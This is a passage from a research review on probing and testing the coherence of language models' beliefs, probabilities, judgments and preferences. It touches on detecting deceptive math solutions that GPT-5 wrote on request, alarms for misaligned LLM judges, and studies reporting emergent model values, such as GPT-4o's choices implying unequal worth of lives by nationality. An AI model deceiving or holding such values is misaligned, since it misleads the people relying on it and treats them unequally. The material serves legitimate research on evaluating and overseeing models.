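Bao and colleagues trained probes on labelled simple statements, some true and some false, then tested them on compound statements about the same facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions. The probes did better on conjunctions for three of the topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations), and the researchers suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

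These results do not show that the model applies "and" and "or" correctly. Bao and colleagues tested conjunctions and disjunctions separately and measured only whether true sentences scored higher than false ones. A probe that ignored the connecting word and counted how many of the two parts were true would have got a perfect result on both tests. It would score true conjunctions 2 and false ones 0 or 1, and it would score true disjunctions 1 or 2 and false ones 0. A stricter test would join the same two statements, one true and one false, once with "and" and once with "or", and check whether the probe's score changes.

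The probes also worked on question answering, which suggests that they had learned more than the form of the training sentences. Bao and colleagues tested them on exam questions from 57 subjects, pairing each question with a right and a wrong answer. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference. Probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions.

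In another test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. One of the probes accepted 80% of its answers, and 64% of those were correct. The probe thus accepted about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. None of these tests was designed to separate facts from such beliefs.

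### Readings that depend on a premise

A probe's reading for a sentence should also change when another sentence in the text entails it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this with premises and hypotheses in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one example, the premise is that the model is looking at a picture correctly described as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". The premise should raise the probe's reading for this hypothesis and lower it for a hypothesis that the premise contradicts. Unrelated sentences and random characters should have no effect.

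The researchers also used school science questions, with relevant facts as premises. The table gives average readings on Llama-2-7B for probes trained with labels on texts that included premises:

| Premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Pictures, supported | Pictures, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
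| None (all hypotheses) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Premises presented as correct had the right effect. But a picture description presented as incorrect had nearly the same effect as one presented as correct. Schouten and colleagues allow that a model might reasonably ignore how a premise is presented and rely on its own assessment. That could make sense for facts about science, but it makes little sense for a description of a picture the model has no access to.

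Irrelevant text also changed the readings. The researchers divided its effect on each hypothesis by the effect of the real premise, so a ratio of 1 means the two effects were equally large. For science probes trained without premises, the average ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

The model was the same in both cases, so the way the researchers trained the probe must account for part of the failure. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the real premises now had a larger effect, which by itself would have reduced 1.04 to roughly 0.7. The remaining errors could come from the probe or the model. A larger model, Llama-2-13B, did not have consistently lower error scores, but the kind of model did matter. With a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, the readings in later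 layers depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise.

The researchers also shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the directions they had found. The readings for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those for contradicted hypotheses rose. The model therefore seems to use these directions, at least in part, when it relates one sentence to another, even though the probes broke several of the rules.

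### Logical rules in model outputs

ProbCT, a benchmark that Richardson and colleagues released in September 2026, checks the outputs of pretrained models against five rules. Its sentences come from databases of word meanings and general facts. Two tests cover exclusivity, one using categories ("A golden retriever is a mammal" and "A golden retriever is a reptile") and the other using places ("Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany"). Both require exactly one sentence in each pair to be true.

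The benchmark has to convert the probability that a word comes next into the probability that it is an acceptable continuation. "Mammal" can be a good ending for a sentence but still be improbable because there are many other good endings. The researchers therefore multiply each word's odds by roughly the number of plausible next words.

The score is the percentage of examples on which a model satisfies the rule with a higher probability than chance. For negation and exclusivity, this requires one converted probability to be above 0.5 and the other below. A model that gives France 0.7 and Germany 0.2 satisfies the rule with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and passes. A model that gives them 0.4 and 0.1 satisfies it with probability 0.42 and fails, although it gives France four times the probability of Germany.

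The table shows the smallest and largest model from each of three families. The last row gives the expected score for numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Categories | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of the rule (bits) | 0.193 | 0.415 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
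| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |
| Random numbers | 66 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The models did far worse than random numbers on negation and places. On transitivity and implication, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. In one implication example, if a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the average probability of the specific fact ("dog") rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while the average for the broader fact ("mammal") fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

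People are more likely to write that a golden retriever is a dog than a mammal, and a better model of text may predict this better, so the result doesn't show that the larger models doubt that retrievers are mammals. Richardson and colleagues also warn against inferring that larger models reason less well. The violation may instead show that the converted probabilities don't measure belief. The results for places depend heavily on the conversion, since two alternatives raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 23.8% to 44.4% and 59.4%. The scores for negation stayed low under all three conversions, so that failure is better established.

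Failures like these suggest a risk in adding rules to a search. If a model's own beliefs break a rule, a search that enforces the rule will penalize them and may instead select the beliefs of a more consistent character that the model can simulate.

### Labels that predict each other

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) adds a requirement that does not come from logic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced it in 2025 as a search for labels, with no probe. The model itself judges how well a set of labels fits together, and the search tries to maximise

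U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

where yᵢ is the proposed label for example xᵢ, I counts the contradictions between labels and α is a weight, usually set to 50 at first. The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high when the model, shown all the other examples with their labels, would expect each remaining label.

The paper illustrates this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logically, exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set labels honesty and cheating as more harmless than their alternatives, and another does the same for lying and correct code. The labels within each of these sets predict each other badly because no familiar concept explains both choices.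 The other two sets follow a regular pattern, with honesty and correct code either both labelled more harmless or both labelled less harmless. The model favours the former because it already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

The search usually starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. The researchers then use the finished labels to fine-tune the model or as examples in its prompt.

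Models fine-tuned on these labels scored within about one percentage point of models fine-tuned on correct labels on school mathematics, common misconceptions (where they reached 91%) and predicting an author's gender (80%). On comparisons of answers to users' requests, they scored 2.5 points higher than models fine-tuned on human annotators' labels. The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

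Logical consistency contributed less than mutual predictability, which the researchers conclude is the main reason for the method's success. Without the consistency rule, results on misconceptions were only moderately worse. On the comparisons of answers, however, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which makes labels easy to predict. The rule was essential there, but only to prevent this one bad solution.

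ICM can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task. The researchers created pairs of poems and labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate the sun with good poetry. ICM also isn't built to favor truth over other familiar concepts, since labels for "what most people believe" would predict each other too. The high score on misconceptions shows that ICM's labels followed truth rather than common belief on that dataset, where the prompt asked whether each claim was true. The researchers could not check whether the Llama models were trained on the benchmark.

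### Why can this work without labels?

According to Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, the information comes from the text on which the model was pretrained. They analyse a close relative of mutual predictability, in which the model predicts each answer from the earlier answers only:

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

They call χ "coherence", but it measures more than whether the answers contradict each other. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. −χ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers in a code based on the model, so sets of answers that are easier to compress get a higher χ.

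The best set of answers may not include the most popular answer to each question. In one example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination, so mayonnaise on both gets the higher score.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a method that combines this score with some correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

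1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e,

N is the number of labels and χ* is the score of the correct answers. If the model needs 100 bits to encode the correct answers, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence is about 80% with 10,000 labels and about 36% with 1,000. With 400 labels, the formula gives no guarantee. A model that needs fewer bits to encode the correct answers gives a better guarantee, which is the argument for starting from a pretrained model.

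The theorem does not cover a search that uses no new labels. For that case, the researchers conjecture that maximising χ alone should do much the same thing, because the pretrained model already contains the effect of its training data. They also note that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not perform best in typical cases, and they did not compare their method with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

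In their experiments, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics questions, using its answers to the other questions as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and accuracy on separate questions rose from about 30% to 40%. In preliminary runs, some searches had settled on answers that fitted together well but were wrong, so the researchers made the model draw half of its new answers from the original prompt.

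In another experiment, a small model judged solutions to harder mathematics problems, some honest and some that GPT-5 had made deceptive on request. GPT-5 wrote both kinds. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one alone, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. The researchers do not know whether the method would detect deception that arises in other ways.

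Qiu and colleagues go further and argue that being plausible across many related contexts is "equivalent to actually being truthful", but their own theory does not support such a strong claim. They answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent by saying that most conflict with the pretraining data and therefore score badly. This is a good reply for falsehoods that the training text contradicts, but it is much weaker for widely repeated misconceptions and for fiction, because a model that has read many Sherlock Holmes stories can predict one fact about Holmes's London from the others. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the pretraining data singles out one set of answers.

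## What can incoherent probabilities refute when no outcomes are known?

Incoherent probabilities refute the claim that all of a model's forecasts come from a single probability distribution. Some patterns of incoherence also prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated, even when nobody knows the outcomes. Incoherence cannot show which forecast is wrong, and coherent forecasts can all be wrong.

The rules for negation, exclusivity, "and" and "or" each test one consequence of coherence. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers them all by treating probabilities as prices for bets.

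### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to rain tomorrow and 0.55 to no rain. A bettor can buy or sell a ticket on each event, priced at its probability, that pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor sells half a ticket on each and collects 0.300 + 0.275 = 0.575. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.075 whether or not it rains.

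A set of bets that wins in every outcome is a Dutch book. By de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it. To find the most profitable one, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with negative numbers for sales. Let zᵢ(ω) be 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. The sure profit is

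L(p) = max over b of [min over ω of Σ bᵢ (zᵢ(ω) − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. Finding the stakes that maximise the guaranteed profit is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. In the example, the bettor earns 0.40b₁ − 0.55b₂ if it rains and −0.60b₁ + 0.45b₂ if it doesn't. Setting both stakes to −½ gives a profit of 0.075 in each case.

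No other stakes can guarantee a larger profit. The forecasts 0.525 and 0.475 are coherent, so every set of bets at those prices has an expected profit of zero under those forecasts, and none can win in every outcome. The model's prices each differ from them by 0.075, which can add at most 0.075 to the profit per unit staked. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that, in general, the largest sure profit per unit staked equals the smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. For an event and its negation, this profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2.

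### Why test all the answers together?

Checking probabilities two at a time can miss incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to each of three countries in which a city might lie. Any two of these probabilities sum to only 0.8, but all three sum to 1.2, and the total can't exceed 1 because the city is in at most one of the countries. If a ticket on a country costs 0.40 and pays 1 when the city is there, a bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each country collects 0.40 and pays out at most 0.33.

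The linear program finds this Dutch book because it includes all the events together. De Finetti's condition is sufficient as well as necessary, so a sure profit of zero means that some probability distribution fits every answer. Andrews can therefore claim that no further test of the same data could reject a model that passes, and he makes a similar argument for tests of choices. The guarantee covers only the answers already given, though. A model that has answered only the question about rain passes automatically, but its answer about no rain may then make a Dutch book possible.

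Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate, a problem Dragonevskiy ran into when training a small language model. He fine-tuned it to answer factual questions and added a penalty for Dutch books. Two of the four runs became coherent but lost accuracy, doing no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. He found two kinds of collapse. The model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme, mutually consistent answers that no longer tracked the truth. He then reduced the weight on coherence, penalised wrong probabilities for known facts and kept the best version from each run. Eight of ten runs met his standard for stability.

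Researchers work with small groups of events because the program needs a list of possible outcomes, and 20 unrelated events have 2²⁰, or about a million. For logical statements in general, checking full coherence is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. The answers must also come from a single forecaster. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

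### Forecasts of stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the linear program to 15 language models. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They scaled the returns to have a standard deviation of one and divided the possible values into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate conversation. The stocks and dates gave 100 cases, and the whole study collected 365,100 forecasts.

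In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two sum to 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges, sell a third of a ticket on the wide one, and make a sure profit of about 0.011.

That was an unusually bad case for this model, whose average sure profit was 0.002. Rounding could explain a sure profit of at most 0.00005. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, so at least one of its 14 forecasts typically had to change by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91,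 although some models may have seen the actual returns in training.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding 16 questions about two stocks together raised the average sure profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, while in the "dispersed" sets they did not. The sure profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002. These differences do not show that the model reasons worse about connected events, because a linked set has one more equation to satisfy, so answers with the same amount of error would also score worse on it.

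Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling could do this by pulling the forecasts for an event and its complement towards 0.7, which would move their sum towards 1.4 when it should be 1.

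Randomness explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But the sure profit fell almost to zero when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one conversation. The model can evidently make its answers consistent when it gives them together, but that is weaker than drawing every answer from one stable set of probabilities.

The test also works before anyone can know the answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked about individual days two, five and ten years in the future and found sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

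### Unstable answers and lasting contradictions

A model may contradict itself because its answers vary with the wording or because its judgments really conflict. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two in seven recent models. The test uses the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where z is something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. For example, a model might give 0.6 to the source being careful, and give its report a 0.9 chance of being true if it is and 0.5 if it isn't. The report should then get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model says 0.80 when asked directly, there is a gap of 0.06.

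GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of each model's gap persisted across them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini's persisted, so asking again would not remove them.

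In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the calculation from the parts went with less accurate direct answers (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since if two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.06, at least one must be wrong by 0.03 or more. The gaps alone can't show which estimate is worse, but Potash's questions had known answers. When the gaps were large, the worse estimate was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the calculation from the parts for Claude Haiku 5.5.

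### What can incoherence prove about calibration?

Coherence compares forecasts with each other, while calibration compares them with outcomes. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that a calibrated forecaster's average answers must be coherent. If the answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of real events are always coherent. So if a forecaster's answers to "A?" and "not A?" average 0.80 and 0.39, which sum to more than 1, at least one set of answers is miscalibrated.

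On individual inputs, neither property implies the other. A forecaster who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every day is always coherent, but is badly calibrated in a place where it rains on half the days. The opposite case takes a little more work:

| Kind of input | Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
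| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Suppose for now that only kinds 1 and 2 occur, equally often, and that A happens on kind 2 but not on kind 1. The forecaster is incoherent on every input. Yet it gives A a probability of 0 whenever A doesn't happen and 1 whenever it does. It always gives "not A" a probability of 0.50, and "not A" is true half the time. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, so counting violations does not measure calibration error.

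Kato considers every pattern of outcomes that logic allows and chooses the one that gives the forecaster the lowest calibration error. The forecaster's actual error must be at least this large. Kato calls such a lower bound, obtained without labels, a certificate.

Now suppose all four kinds are equally common. Both questions have an average answer of 0.50, so the averages reveal no error. If A happens exactly when the forecaster gives it 1, the answers to "A?" are perfect. "Not A" then always happens on kind 3, where the forecaster gives it 0.75, and never happens on kind 4, where the forecaster gives it 0.25. The error is 0.25 on half the inputs for one of the two questions, so the average error is 0.25 × ½ × ½ = 1/16. Kato proves that no other pattern of outcomes would make the error smaller.

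The average sure profit from Dutch books on these four pairs is 3/16. Anyone who reported that as the calibration error would be claiming three times what the answers prove. (It is a valid lower bound for a stricter kind of calibration, which compares forecasts with frequencies separately for each pair of answers.)

For forecasters with finitely many possible answers, the certificate also equals the largest average profit a bettor can guarantee when the stake on each question depends only on the forecaster's answer to that question. In a Dutch book against a single input, by contrast, the bettor can see all the answers before choosing the stakes.

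A certificate of zero means "not refuted", because some pattern of outcomes, though not necessarily the real one, would make the forecaster calibrated. So answers to a single question can never produce a positive certificate unless the event is certain or impossible. For example, a forecaster that always gives rain 0.7 would be calibrated if it rained on 70% of days. A positive certificate doesn't identify the faulty answers. In the example with averages of 0.80 and 0.39, the answers to "A?" would be calibrated if A happened 80% of the time, and those to "not A?" if A happened 61% of the time.

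The exact bound can also be unstable. With kinds 1 and 2 alone, if the answers to "not A?" change from 0.50 on both to 0.499 and 0.501, the certificate jumps from zero to just over 0.25, because the two kinds of input now have different answers and can no longer be averaged together. Kato therefore limits how quickly the stakes can change as the answer changes. This gives a smaller bound that changes smoothly and, with unlimited data, is positive in exactly the same cases as the exact bound.

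### Seven positive certificates

Kato tested four systems that assign probabilities to categories: the commercial decision model Jev, the open model Eikos-4B, its base model Qwen3.5-4B, and a classifier built on DeBERTa. The systems sorted texts from two public datasets, one with four categories and one with 14. For each text in the first dataset, they answered a multiple-choice question about its category and separate questions about whether it did or did not belong to each category. Kato registered the analysis before collecting the main data. One of the eight combinations of system and dataset failed the registered pilot criterion, so Kato did not collect the main data for it.

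All seven remaining certificates were positive. Each is a lower bound on the calibration error, averaged over the questions with weights fixed in advance. The bounds ranged from 2.9 percentage points, for Jev on the first dataset, to 19.4, for Qwen3.5-4B on the second. The method allows a 5% chance that any of the seven bounds is too high. Ruling out perfect calibration took between 170 and 1,580 texts, depending on the system and dataset.

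The datasets do have labels, so Kato could estimate the calibration errors directly. In every case, the certificate was between about half and nine tenths of the estimate, so the label-free method found a large part of the error in these systems. Bets with the same stakes on every text did nearly as well, so most of what the method detected was already visible in the average answers.

These results depend on the texts being independent samples and on the stated logical relations being correct. When Kato deliberately left one category out of the list, a perfectly calibrated forecaster received a positive certificate.

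### Judges who disagree

Disagreement between judges can limit how accurate they can all be, even if they give no probabilities. Two judges who disagree cannot both be right, just as two probes cannot, but two who agree may both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The user chooses a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would give every judge at least that accuracy.

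His example has 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. A human panel preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. Suppose we require both judges to be right on more than two thirds of the comparisons in each category of the answer key. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so it can meet this requirement only if the first answer is correct in at most 5 comparisons. Similarly, the panel's 10 choices of the second answer allow at most 14 comparisons in that category, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one judge must fail the requirement.

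Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit at 46% instead of two thirds, but the totals do not support that figure. With an answer key of 6, 15 and 4, both judges could be right on at least two thirds of each category, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. By his count, GPT-4 matched the majority vote of human experts on only 14% of the ties, so checking the totals alone can miss a serious failure.

Comparing the judges question by question reveals more than comparing their totals. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) considers two judges with identical totals who never give the same answer to the same question. The totals show nothing wrong, but at most one judge can be right on each question, so their accuracies cannot sum to more than 100%.

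Like Kato's certificates, the alarm does not show who is wrong. The question may not even have a correct answer. The human experts in this benchmark agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on one question in five, their average accuracy can be at most 90%, whatever the correct answers are.

### From stated probabilities to activations

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that answers may be incoherent because the model's beliefs break the rules of probability or because the method of asking does not convey those beliefs faithfully.

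Dragonevskiy describes a case in which training rewards contradictory answers. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it, each writes half the training text, and the style of a passage identifies its author 80% of the time. The best predictor of this text assigns the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. A bettor can exploit the difference, although both numbers are correct predictions of what the author will write. They contradict each other only if we interpret them as the model's own belief about the claim.

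Activations also appear to contain information about confidence that the stated probabilities leave out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answers were correct. The probes' predictions were much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar improvement. But a probe trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect learns how often the model is right, so some of the improvement may come from the labels. The improvement therefore does not show that the model had a well-calibrated belief and misreported it.

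Stated confidence has some basis in the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that activations explain differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens do not. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations recorded just before Gemma 3 27B answered helped predict both its stated confidence and a separate measure of confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the overlap between the two. The paper interprets both measures as incomplete readouts of a richer internal representation. The same activations were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.59, where 0.5 is guessing), so richer information about confidence need not come with more accurate information about the facts.

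These experiments examine confidence one question at a time. To check whether a probe's readings for related events are consistent, a researcher could run the linear program on them, just as others have applied logical rules to probes. The readings would also have to measure the same set of beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the beliefs of the base model from those of a particular conversation or persona, and finds that beliefs change meaningfully as a model reasons. Two readings taken at different points in a model's reasoning could therefore conflict because its beliefs changed between them.

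## Does a consistent ranking show that a model represents a value or a scale?

A consistent ranking shows that a single scale can describe a model's choices or a probe's readings. It does not show what the scale measures, or whether it affects anything the model does besides comparing options. Researchers have still inferred value systems from consistent choices, and have trained probes to give consistent rankings in order to find scales such as size or sentiment in activations.

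### From choices to utilities

Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over an umbrella, and an umbrella over a parrot. No ranking fits these choices. They are also exploitable, like probabilities that allow a Dutch book, because the model would pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with. If each choice were a coin flip, one triple in four would form a cycle on average, so a much lower rate is evidence that the answers are not random.

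A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers usually fit a random utility model. In the version that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, the utility of each option x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), following a bell curve. The option with the higher utility on a given occasion wins, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

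where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Let the means be 1 for the parrot, 0.5 for the bicycle and 0 for the umbrella, and let every variance be 0.5. The parrot then beats the bicycle 69% of the time, the bicycle beats the umbrella 69% of the time, and the parrot beats the umbrella 84% of the time. If the parrot beat the umbrella only half the time, no choice of means and variances would fit all three figures. Researchers fit the model to some of the choices and measure how well it predicts the rest.

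### The case for emergent values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method to argue that language models develop value systems that nobody designed. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm picked the most informative pairs to ask about.

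Larger models expressed stronger preferences, and their choices contained fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

The researchers then tested whether the utilities behaved like those of an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent values a lottery L at the average utility of its possible outcomes:

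U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o).

The gap between the two sides shrank as models grew, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

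These results are good evidence that the choices were not random, but they do not establish a perfect ranking. There are about 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes, so a cycle rate just under 1% allows about 200,000 cycles. The trend with model size is also ambiguous, because a more capable model would presumably rank countries by population more consistently too, and that ranking would not be a value.

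### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models work harder to get what they strongly prefer, as people usually do. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the choices passed the transitivity checks.

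Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promises.

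| Comparison | Share of wins | Model–task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked over low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Appeal for effort over no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" over "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcome was small. The judges could detect better work, since they did so when the prompt included an appeal for effort. The promises were not too weak either, because larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the writing compared with a prompt with no promise. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

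Texts written with a harmful cause at stake won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written with no sponsor. What the sponsor promises can therefore affect the writing, though the models may have reacted to the mention of something harmful rather than to the prospect of bringing it about.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere. Their results support this for the quality of writing. The results are weaker evidence that the models have no preferences at all, since a model trained to do its best for every user might rank outcomes and still not write better to get the one it prefers. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted where they advised people to donate and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman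 did not test the latest frontier models.

The high accuracy also needs careful interpretation because the outcomes in three of the four areas included a number of lives saved, and a model that mostly compared those numbers would have been easy to predict. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.921, for the policies, which included no such number.

### One noisy order, several orders or none

When a model picks x over y 60% of the time, it may be applying one ranking with frequent errors, switching between several rankings, or using no ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, separated these cases with three tests. The first requires a single order that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises this to 90%. The third asks whether some mixture of orders could produce the probabilities. With three options, a mixture is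 possible exactly when

0 ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Four invented cases show how the tests differ:

| x over y | y over z | x over z | One order, at least 50% | One order, at least 90% | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

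A model could produce the third case, where each option beats the next 60% of the time, by using the order xyz 40% of the time and the orders yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time each. Each answer would then come from a proper ranking, even though the majority preferences form a cycle. No ranking or mixture of rankings can produce the last case.

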